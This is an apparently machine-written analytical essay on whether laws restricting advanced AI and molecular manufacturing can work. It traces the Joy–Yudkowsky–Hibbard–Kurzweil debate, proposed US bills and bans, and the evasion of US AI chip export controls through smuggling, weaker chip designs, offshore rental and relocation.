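# Evading laws that restrict AI or nanotechnology, and who keeps developing under them

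## What is restricted, and the forms a restriction can take

Governments restrict many technologies by law, including explosives and dangerous pathogens. Since about 2000, a small circle of writers has argued over whether such laws could work against two technologies that did not exist at the time: artificial intelligence (AI) that outdoes people at most mental work, and molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules under programmed control. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, which means not developing such technologies at all. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied a year later that humanity lacks the unity to carry it out. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used the word "ultratechnology" for inventions that could transform or end human civilisation.

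A restriction is any legal limit on developing, making, transferring or using a technology. Restrictions range from a duty to file a report to a ban with prison terms, and arguments against a ban may be weak when applied to a reporting duty.

### Molecular manufacturing

The idea of molecular manufacturing comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into chosen patterns. His later design, which the charity evaluator GiveWell described in its June 2015 review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, looks more like a factory. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is a near-synonym for molecular manufacturing.

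Drexler's "nanofactory" might fit on a desk and would build objects from simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, arrays of tiny devices would each hold a reactive molecule, and motors and gearboxes would move it to a set position, where it would bond to the object being built. A data file would specify the sequence and positions, as in a 3D printer. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a solution until they meet, so chemists can't control which one goes where in this way. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* proposes placing molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a ten-billionth of a metre). Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and the system would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours.

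A factory with that range could also make another factory. Drexler's figures include production systems that double the stock of capital in under 10⁴ seconds. At exactly that rate, one nanofactory would become about a thousand in 28 hours, after ten doublings, and about a billion in three and a half days, after thirty. Feedstock, energy and space would run short long before that, so the calculation only illustrates the principle. Such growth causes alarm because a very small manufacturing base could produce weapons cheaply and in bulk. GiveWell guessed that the worrying products would include new kinds of drone and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium.

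Factories that make factories differ from "grey goo", the scenario in which tiny free-living machines copy themselves until they have consumed the earth's resources. Drexler holds that grey goo could arise only by deliberate design, and he ranks it well below the weapons risk.

None of this describes the nanotechnology already on sale. The US government's definition of nanotechnology covers all work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, including carbon nanotubes and the microscopes that can move single atoms. A carbon nanotube is a material. It cannot assemble a large object from a data file or make more nanotubes. GiveWell knew of arguments that molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe, but of none that other nanotechnology could. A safety rule for nanotube dust therefore has no bearing on the debate, though a carelessly drafted ban on "nanotechnology" would affect nanotube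 makers first.

Whether anyone can build a nanofactory remains an open question. A report by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable basis for prediction. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. GiveWell's quick review, now more than ten years old, found no consensus and no focused research effort.

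### Advanced AI

Modern AI systems, by contrast, exist and are widely sold. Developers train such a system instead of writing out its rules. They start with a very large set of numbers, run data through them, measure the error in the output, and adjust each number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the system without repeating the training. Running a trained system is called inference.

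Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Some proposed laws apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs or more. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ a second at the precision common in training, so one chip would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, but chips in practice run well below their peak, so a month is more realistic.

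Regulators are therefore interested in hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development" and note that their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. (Both work at Yudkowsky's organisation, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) But they think the amount of compute used in a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they use it largely because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write the rule it would prefer.

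Molecular manufacturing currently has no known scarce input that lawmakers could restrict. Its proposed raw materials are among the most common elements on earth, and nobody knows which tools would be scarce.

### From disclosure to ban

Restrictions range from weak to strong, and one American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, contains several. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it was still in committee in both chambers in early November.

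The weakest form is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to report something but otherwise lets it carry on. For example, the Sanders–Casar bill would require firms to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An audit goes further, because someone other than the developer examines the system. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the US Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for the most advanced systems, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill.

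A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an official permits it. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and separate approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But current federal policy, under Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

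Export controls apply the same logic at the border but do not restrict domestic activity. The United States already controls exports of AI chips, and the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan), a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2026, would tighten oversight of exports to what its full title calls "covered high-risk actors".

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses one, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. The Energy Department bill sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets it ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and The Standard reports that the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. The consequences of crossing a threshold can range from having to fill in a form to a prison sentence. A threshold ranks high on the scale only when the rule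 forbids training above it.

A moratorium forbids an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. In 2023 more than a thousand scientists and industry figures asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. A moratorium with a condition like this can end within months, or it can effectively become a ban if the condition is never met.

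A ban has no end date. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently forbid artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violators. Its sponsors have already had trouble defining superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. The summary's definition would include a system that only equalled people, but the bill's might not.

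Voluntary limits fall outside the scale. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that drops such a standard breaks no law. Casar had objected to this approach in September, telling reporters that commitments based on firms' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

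### Research, production, transfer and use

A full description of a rule includes the act it restricts as well as its strength. The Sanders–Casar bill lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing separately, which makes sense because each act leaves different evidence that inspectors would look for and violators would try to hide.

Research, the search for knowledge of how to do something, may need little more than people and computers, and the same work often has harmless purposes. According to GiveWell, the fields most likely to lead to a nanofactory are DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy, which scientists pursue for other reasons. A law against research towards molecular manufacturing would have to cover those fields or rely on what researchers say they intend.

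Production means a training run or, one day, building a nanofactory. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips in buildings with large power supplies, which gives inspectors something to count. The data-centre moratorium applies even earlier, to the capacity for production.

Transfer covers passing chips, weights or designs from one party to another. The law may treat these alike, but smuggling a chip moves it from one party's stock to another's, while stealing weights copies a file and leaves the original in place.

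Use means running the finished system. Scher and Thiergart treat it as a separate problem from locating chips and limiting training, and a hard one, because the monitor must know about every running copy. Drexler has suggested building limits into nanofactories so that they could make only certain products and no weapons. The Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology likewise recommend design features for any device that copies itself.

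These differences leave gaps between rules. The pause in the House bill would forbid training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) covered systems, and deploying unreleased ones. According to The Standard, it would not withdraw systems already on the market. The pause would therefore address worries about the next generation of systems much more than worries about existing ones.

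### Catalytic technologies

How much evasion it takes to defeat a law depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky distinguished technologies whose effect grows with the number of users from those he called catalytic, such as AI and nanotechnology. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food, he wrote, want to keep the practice from becoming common enough to affect society much. He thought this at least vaguely plausible, because a strong enough backlash might leave cloning secretive, expensive and confined to a few countries. A law against cloning would then have largely succeeded even if some clones were born. Opponents of AI or nanotechnology need a stricter goal, which is to prevent the technology "from ever once being developed by any party".

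To see how much these standards differ, suppose that a hundred groups would pursue a technology if it were legal, and that under a ban each has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The ban then prevents 99 per cent of the activity on average, which would be a success for a ban on cloning. But the chance that no group succeeds is only 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the technology is catalytic, one success is enough to defeat the ban, so it fails more often than it works. To bring the chance of failure below 5 per cent, the law would have to cut each group's chance to about one in two thousand. Real groups are neither equal nor independent, but the standard for catalytic technologies is harder to meet whatever the exact figures.

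This argument assumes that the first success is decisive. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design might far surpass human ability before anyone else could respond. For molecular manufacturing, the corresponding mechanism is a factory that makes factories. Neither is certain. In the same work, Yudkowsky also considered AIs of roughly human ability that take up ordinary roles in the economy, in which case being first would matter very little. He wrote that whether attack beats defence at the limits of technology "could go either way". The specialists GiveWell interviewed thought a close observer of the field was very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous nanotechnology unless a secret programme produced it, which suggests there would be time to react.

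Experience with AI so far does little to test Yudkowsky's claim, which concerned a self-improving system beyond human level. Several companies now sell weaker systems of broadly similar ability, and no single release has given its maker lasting control over the rest. "Catalytic" describes a predicted effect, not a fixed property of everything called AI. If rivals could match or contain the first system to succeed, delaying such systems and keeping them rare would again be useful, and even a ban that some developers evaded would do some good.

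Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Casar has met resistance, some of it from the technology industry, to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement.

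The case for any particular restriction therefore depends on whether people who want the forbidden result can still get it, who continues the work once those willing to obey have stopped, and whether a rule aimed at a narrow target stays narrow.

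## The argument that a ban fails and favours the least careful

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, first gave his warning in a short talk in October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. Wired published a longer version in April 2000 under the title "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included AI) as one problem, because he expected all three to produce things that copy themselves. A germ or machine of that kind could go on spreading after a single accident or attack. He also expected these technologies to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them to sell, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

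Joy (2000) rejected two other responses before he settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The first was to colonise space, but this would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. The second was to build defences, such as the protective nanotechnology that Drexler had proposed in *Engines of Creation*. Joy feared that a defence able to hunt down dangerous replicators might also attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body.

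Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. By Joy's account, the Americans realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so they would be safer never creating them. The renunciation of biological and chemical weapons then became part of international law through treaties of 1972 and 1993.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, points out that the Soviet Union and a number of other signatories secretly expanded their biological weapons programmes after the convention, which had no means of investigating violations or enforcing its rules. Those programmes caused no global catastrophe, so the convention may have done some good despite the cheating.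 But with a catalytic technology, a single hidden programme on the Soviet scale could be enough to cause one.

Joy knew that verification would be hard. Nuclear inspectors could measure radioactivity and distinguish military from commercial uses reasonably well, but he conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined and can be copied freely. He expected the new technologies to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them personally.

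Joy's proposal depended on the large assumption that people could agree as a species on what they wanted and where they were going. It also depended on some forecasts, one of which has failed. He thought the breakthrough that would enable Drexler's assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected to Joy's constant use of the word "we". His reasoning runs through several passages of *Creating Friendly AI*, and it comes to five steps, the third and fifth of which are inferences from the others:

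1. No "we" exists that can bind every state and group to a decision not to build AI.
2. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, whatever the law says about AI.
3. The ability to build AI therefore reaches noncompliant states, then smaller factions, then individuals.
4. Developers who obey a ban are, on average, more careful than those who defy it.
5. A ban therefore delays AI only a little and puts it in worse hands.

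To support his claim about "we", he wrote that people united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other nations might adopt an official policy against AI. He argued that anyone who claimed to be able to halt progress in computing should first, as a test case, get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

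The comparison with hunger is loose. Ending hunger requires governments to do a lot every year, whereas a ban requires people to refrain from something, and a few powerful states can sometimes make the rest comply. Yudkowsky did not discuss this kind of enforcement in 2001, though it became central to his later position.

The steps about computing assume that researchers with more computing power need less insight to build an AI. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed as a line that starts far above human ability and slowly descends towards a row of peaks representing the best current projects. In this picture, AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. If nobody builds one then, the line keeps falling until any good programmer can do it, and eventually somebody does it by accident.

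In March 2001 he put a single chip at around a billion operations per second. An H100 performs up to about a million times as many, though this overstates the gain because its arithmetic is less precise. The premise that computing gets cheaper has therefore held up well, but the inference that AI will come within reach of individuals has so far held up less well. Although better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, individuals still cannot afford the hardware behind the most capable systems.

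The same trade between computing power and skill gave Yudkowsky a second reason to oppose delay. He used "Friendly AI" for a system that reliably benefits people and does not harm them, and he thought that making one required understanding that faster chips would not supply. If a ban slowed AI research but not chip-making, whoever eventually built an AI would need less skill than today's researchers would, and would be less likely to have the skill to make it safe. He guessed that, with a great excess of computing power, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects but not among a hundred. This part of the argument applies even if the people who defy a ban mean as well as those who obey it.

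Yudkowsky's claim about carefulness combines two arguments. The first is a selection effect, in which a restriction changes the mix of developers because some obey it and others do not. He wrote that if AI research were outlawed, the most advanced project would be far more likely to belong to "a fringe group, rogue state, or some other social faction" that cared less about safety. The second is that a ban would change the conditions developers work under. It would stop academics from spreading ideas about safety, take projects out of public view, and prevent informal pressure among colleagues. Even a conscientious developer who went into hiding would lose these influences. Yudkowsky allowed that a noncompliant group might still take safety seriously. He offered no evidence about real developers, and little existed in 2001.

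The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the claims about "we" and about cheap computing show, at most, that somebody will build AI eventually, not that it will happen soon. Yudkowsky spoke of a delay of "a few years", but he also wrote that a ban would considerably slow AI relative to computing power, which he counted as a harm. A ban that held for thirty years would fail by his standard for catalytic technologies, yet it could greatly help people who used the time to work out how to build AI safely. In 2001 he saw little value in waiting, because he believed he already had the outline of a workable theory. He expected the safety work to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI.

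He recommended what he called selective support, choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding it up. Unlike a ban, this brings some benefit before its supporters win political power. He had a stake in the question, because his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, had its own AI project. He also opposed regulation short of a ban, partly because he thought no law could both guarantee a safe AI and let a court check compliance.

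### A developer who planned to evade the law

Before he answered Joy, Yudkowsky had described himself as the sort of developer a ban would not stop. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he was still revising in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how a small group might create a self-improving AI by 2010 or, preferably, 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a smarter-than-human AI to exist first.

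The plan called on its supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He did not think a complete and enforceable ban was likely in the United States unless the subject became a major public issue, and he expected milder measures such as disclosure rules or a ban on government funding. If the restrictions were stricter, he considered moving the project abroad and, under a complete ban, working in secret. He hoped that a visible readiness to leave would deter legislators, because a ban would then drive an industry out of their country without stopping the work. He thought this had only a slight chance of working, so in his view the group really had to be ready to move.

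This is weak evidence about developers in general, because it is one man's statement of intent and no legislature passed the law that would have tested it. Yudkowsky later added a note saying that much of the plan had been obsolete since July 2000, though its strategies remained a fallback. It does show that, years before there was anything to relocate, at least one would-be developer thought of using a threat to relocate as a political weapon.

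This example also fits poorly with the claim that people who obey the law are more careful. Within about two years, the person who planned to defy the law wrote a nearly book-length work on making AI safe, and he is unlikely to have considered himself careless. People who believe their project will save the world have a motive both to take care over it and to ignore anyone who tells them to stop. His timetable suggests that such a belief can also make people rush.

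Even this small project would have needed help from large organisations. Yudkowsky imagined one or two full-time developers at the start and perhaps a couple of dozen staff later, but he expected to run the final program on rented supercomputers. The plan relied on suppliers who believed in the project or would "turn a blind eye". A government could still regulate those suppliers even if it could not find the developers.

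### Hibbard on who owns the machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that whoever had the largest computers would build the most powerful AI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) agreed that the breakthrough ideas would come from individual researchers, but he expected wealthy organisations to buy those ideas, read them in public journals, or seize them. The most powerful AIs would then run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

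This objection disputes the inference that cheap computing makes the lone individual a threat. When the price of computing falls, an organisation with a million times an individual's budget can still buy a million times as much. The individual might eventually match what the organisation could do years earlier, but not what it can do by then. If the danger comes mainly from the most powerful systems, as Hibbard believed, a government can concentrate on a fairly small number of rich owners. Yudkowsky's worry still applies if a system of some fixed ability is dangerous even when others have better ones.

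Hibbard also attacked the claim that law-abiding developers are the careful ones. Yudkowsky trusted the brightest researchers and expected them to work on the most advanced projects. Hibbard replied that their employers would decide what the AI was for, and that companies would use it for profit and governments for political and military power. He thought regulation had to make the leading developers careful, as it does the makers of cars and household chemicals. So the mix of developers may matter less than how much the rule changes the behaviour of those who obey it.

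Later in the same month, Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the objection that regulation would slow the projects that complied and let an unsafe outlaw project finish first. He argued that hiding would also hinder the outlaw, which would have to conceal its large computers, skilled staff and use of networks, while lawful projects could draw openly on the resources of big companies and government agencies. He found it plausible that the United States would set up a safe-AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and noted that the American defence budget was then about $400 billion a year. If hiding hinders a project more than compliance does, regulation favours the careful, contrary to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

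None of this supports Joy's call for relinquishment. Hibbard called the prohibition of AI "technically impossible and politically unlikely", and he expected outlaw projects to become harder to prevent as the technology matured. His argument depends on a large lawful project that can win the race. A complete ban removes that competitor, so only the difficulty of hiding would hold the outlaws back. His reply therefore supports licensing much better than relinquishment, though Yudkowsky rejected both.

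Hibbard's case has other weaknesses. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and any rapid acceleration, which would give regulators time to act. They would have no such time if a small team leapt ahead through a single insight. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and hoped that non-democracies would gradually disappear, or that richer democracies would build a safe system first. China, now home to several leading AI developers, is still not a democracy. He also wrote as though an AI would stay on its owner's giant computer, but a thief who copies the weights can run it elsewhere.

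Still, on the question of hardware he described the AI industry of the 2020s better than Yudkowsky did.

### Narrow relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, accepted part of Joy's remedy. In an article for *CIO Magazine* that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he called for relinquishment "at the right level". One of his examples was the institute's guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's proposed "broadcast architecture", in which a device would have to fetch the codes for copying itself from a secure central server, so the copying would stop if the server stopped sending them.

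Kurzweil rejected any broader relinquishment. He thought a general campaign for it would distract people from developing ethical standards and defensive technologies. He also thought that very restrictive regulation and secret government programmes, together with the underground development he considered inevitable, would create an unstable world in which dangerous applications would probably dominate.

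He therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that a broad ban puts technology in worse hands, but disagreed about how much unity a restriction requires. A nanotechnologist who gives up free-living replicators can still make medicines, materials and, one day, nanofactories, so most of the field has little reason to cheat. A rule against free-living replicators can therefore succeed without the universal "we" that Yudkowsky thought impossible, provided that the main danger is accident or carelessness. It does very little against somebody who wants such a replicator as a weapon, because that person will not use the central server. Kurzweil's excerpted argument also gives no evidence that underground work is inevitable or would be large enough to matter.

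Hughes took a similar middle position and faced the same difficulty. He wrote that moratoria on emerging technologies "cannot and will not be implemented", because the technologies' benefits are too great and because governments will want to study defences. He proposed global regulation instead, with inspectors and compelling sanctions. Yet he also wrote, in his history of arms control, that neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections of nuclear facilities at any time and place, and that the United Nations could not put enough pressure on several states to make them cooperate. The regulator he proposed would need much of the unity that he thought a ban lacked, though countries would have to give up less than under a ban.

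### How Yudkowsky came to support a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky moved away from his 2001 position in stages. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared strategies by how many people had to cooperate. He considered strategies that needed everyone unworkable. Those that needed a majority could sometimes succeed, but only with some luck and after a movement had put years of enormous effort into public policy. He warned that the movements people read about in history books are mostly the ones that succeeded, and that far more failed. He preferred "local" strategies, in which a small group with enough talent and money does the job itself, because he thought raising a hundred million dollars was much easier than achieving global political change.

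Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) mentioned Joy's proposal and replied that the benefits and competitive advantage of AI would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". They still recommended research on Friendly AI. But they also described AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law" (the trend of steadily cheaper computing). That is hard to reconcile with the 2001 picture, in which cheaper chips gradually replace the researchers' work.

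By March 2023, Yudkowsky was demanding something stricter than Joy had. His *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as methods improved. International agreements would keep the work from moving elsewhere. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

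| Step in the argument | Yudkowsky in 2001 | Yudkowsky in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No "we" can bind everyone | Decisive against a ban | Signatories should bind outsiders by force if necessary |
| Computing power keeps getting cheaper | Nobody can stop it | Chip tracking and a falling ceiling can offset the growing power of each chip |
| AI spreads to the noncompliant | Bound to happen | A danger that enforcement must prevent |
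| The obedient are more careful | A reason to let them continue | Care would not save them or anyone else |
| A ban delays AI only a little and puts it in worse hands | True | False if governments enforce it everywhere |

He still believed that a single success anywhere is enough for disaster, which is why the moratorium allows no exceptions. He was also still pessimistic about politics. In the article, he imagines himself and his partner calling it "a miracle" if governments adopted such a policy. In 2001 he had not sought universal agreement because he thought it improbable, but in 2023 he asked for it anyway.

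The larger change was in his view of the developers who would obey a ban. His 2001 argument depended on their having a good chance of building AI safely, since otherwise nothing is lost by stopping them. By 2023 he no longer believed they had one. He wrote that researchers had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of that day, and that making AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, with no second attempt if the first one failed. He called AI a technology that "can have no true owner" and that would kill people in America and China alike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares again argued for a halt, makes the same point in its title, where "anyone" includes careful developers.

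Whether a ban lowers the risk depends on how much safer careful developers are than careless ones, and on how likely the ban is to hold. Suppose that careful developers would cause a catastrophe one time in five and careless ones three times in five, and that a ban prevents the catastrophe if it holds but leaves only careless developers if it fails. The ban then lowers the risk only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of holding. If the two figures are instead 99 and 100 per cent, a ban with more than a 1 per cent chance of holding lowers the risk. Yudkowsky could therefore continue to believe that outlaws are less careful and that a ban will probably fail, and still favour one.

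The sum leaves out the benefits of AI and the harm that enforcement might do, and his critics pressed him on these omissions. In the forum discussion beneath excerpts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter accepted that the plan made sense for somebody almost certain of catastrophe, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 per cent. Another recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. A third pointed out that both times a nuclear power was attacking a non-nuclear one. The two cases suggest that force can sometimes stop a weak state's programme, but they give little guidance about attacking a data centre in China or Russia.

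So he had two separate reasons for changing his mind, and a reader may accept one without the other. A reader who thinks governments can control chips, but that careful developers will probably succeed, has grounds for supporting licensing and little need for a worldwide halt. If the reader instead thinks that careful developers will fail and that governments can't control chips, they will expect the danger but see no way to prevent it.

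### Evidence that would bear on each premise

The record of existing treaties is the best guide to whether anyone can bind every state. The relevant facts are how many parties cheated, how long the others took to notice, and whether sanctions or force changed the behaviour of states that had refused to join. Nuclear and biological weapons are the obvious cases, but neither offers anything like the commercial rewards of AI, so success in controlling them would be only partial evidence that a ban on AI could work.

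The price of computing is easy to track, but a noncompliant group has to pay the full cost of building a system of a given ability. That cost falls as methods improve and as chips get cheaper. Evidence that governments had slowed either trend would count against the assumption that these trends continue regardless of the law.

How quickly AI spreads can be measured by the lag between a leading developer reaching a level of ability and a small group matching it. A short lag supports Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, and a long or growing one supports Hibbard's. But the measurement must distinguish groups that did the work themselves from groups that copied a leader's published research or weights. A ban that stopped the leaders would also stop the supply of new research and weights to copy, so a lag that is short without a ban could become long under one.

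Carefulness is harder to test in advance because nobody knows who would obey a law that does not exist. As a rough substitute, researchers could compare the safety testing and accident records of firms that follow existing rules with those of firms that break them. They could also study fields where people kept working in secret after a ban, to see whether they became more reckless.

The most direct evidence on this conclusion would be how long past restrictions delayed a technology and who succeeded first after they failed. Progress in making AI safe also matters. If careful developers found a reliable safety method that outlaws would probably ignore, Yudkowsky's 2001 argument would regain much of its force. If even the most careful developers kept losing control of their systems, there would be less reason to worry that a ban takes AI away from people who can control it.

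## What counts as evasion, and how much of it there is

In his 2001 argument, Yudkowsky assumed that people who want a forbidden technology will find a way to get it. American controls on selling AI chips to China are a partial test of that assumption, because they have been in force since October 2022 and Chinese developers badly want the chips. The test is partial because the controls restrict one input to AI in certain countries, not AI research itself.

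Evasion means getting the restricted result despite the rule. People may break the rule (violation), use lawful means it does not cover (avoidance), or move the activity elsewhere (relocation). A rule may also stop covering what matters while it remains in force and people still obey it (obsolescence).

### Four forms of evasion

People mostly violate the chip controls by smuggling, which means sending restricted chips to China without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. This is illegal even if the chips pass through other countries on the way.

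Avoidance began soon after the controls did. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, responded to the 2022 limits with two weaker models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. After the Commerce Department tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it. Those chips had about as much computing capacity as 220,000 Nvidia H100s.

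It is debatable whether Nvidia's sale of the H20 to China counts as evasion. Nvidia complied if the government only wanted to keep a certain grade of chip out of China. But if the government wanted to limit China's total computing capacity, the sales undermined that aim, because China could get the same capacity by buying more of the weaker chips.

The smaller pieces were expensive, however. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese buyers paid about $80,000 for each H100-equivalent of H20 capacity. For the servers in the largest smuggling case, its figures imply about $18,000 at the manufacturer's price, or about $35,000 if the smugglers doubled that price. The comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because an H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, and the H20 also has fast memory, which matters a lot for running a trained system. Still, the gap is wide enough to explain why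 some buyers preferred to break the law.

Renting chips abroad is another kind of avoidance. A company in China can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, have the chips there process it, and receive the results without any chip crossing the Chinese border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS once advised that its regulations did not cover a firm providing computing capacity in this way, since the firm ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 BIS forbade exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address whether renting out a chip's output counted.

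As a result, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Such a data centre can involve several forms of evasion at once, because its owner has relocated the hardware, its Chinese tenants are avoiding the rule, and some of its chips may later be smuggled into China.

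Moving abroad, as Yudkowsky once considered doing, works less well against the chip controls than it would against a domestic ban on AI research. The United States claims authority over advanced chips anywhere in the world, even those made in Taiwan, so a developer who moves to Malaysia still needs hardware that American rules cover.

The growth of cloud computing also shows how a rule can become obsolete. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a new rule on remote access, saying that advances in cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use American chips remotely and that its protections needed to be aligned with the controls on physical shipment. The older controls still stopped Chinese firms from buying the chips, but firms no longer had to own a chip to use it. Better training methods could have a similar effect if they let developers use permitted chips for work that once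 required forbidden ones.

China's own chips might one day make the controls obsolete too, but they had not by early 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

### Why the law treats them differently

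A smuggled chip is as useful for training an AI as a rented one. With a catalytic technology, where what matters is whether anyone succeeds, the legal difference between smuggling and renting doesn't affect the danger.

The law treats smuggling, designing around a limit, relocation and obsolete rules differently because it is supposed to punish people only for what it had already forbidden. Prosecutors can charge a smuggler, but they have to prove what the smuggler did and usually what the smuggler knew. A firm that designs a chip to fall just under a published limit has committed no offence, and the government can only change the limit for the future. When developers relocate, governments may have to agree on whose law applies. When a rule becomes obsolete, there may be nobody to accuse, and officials have to notice the change and write a new rule.

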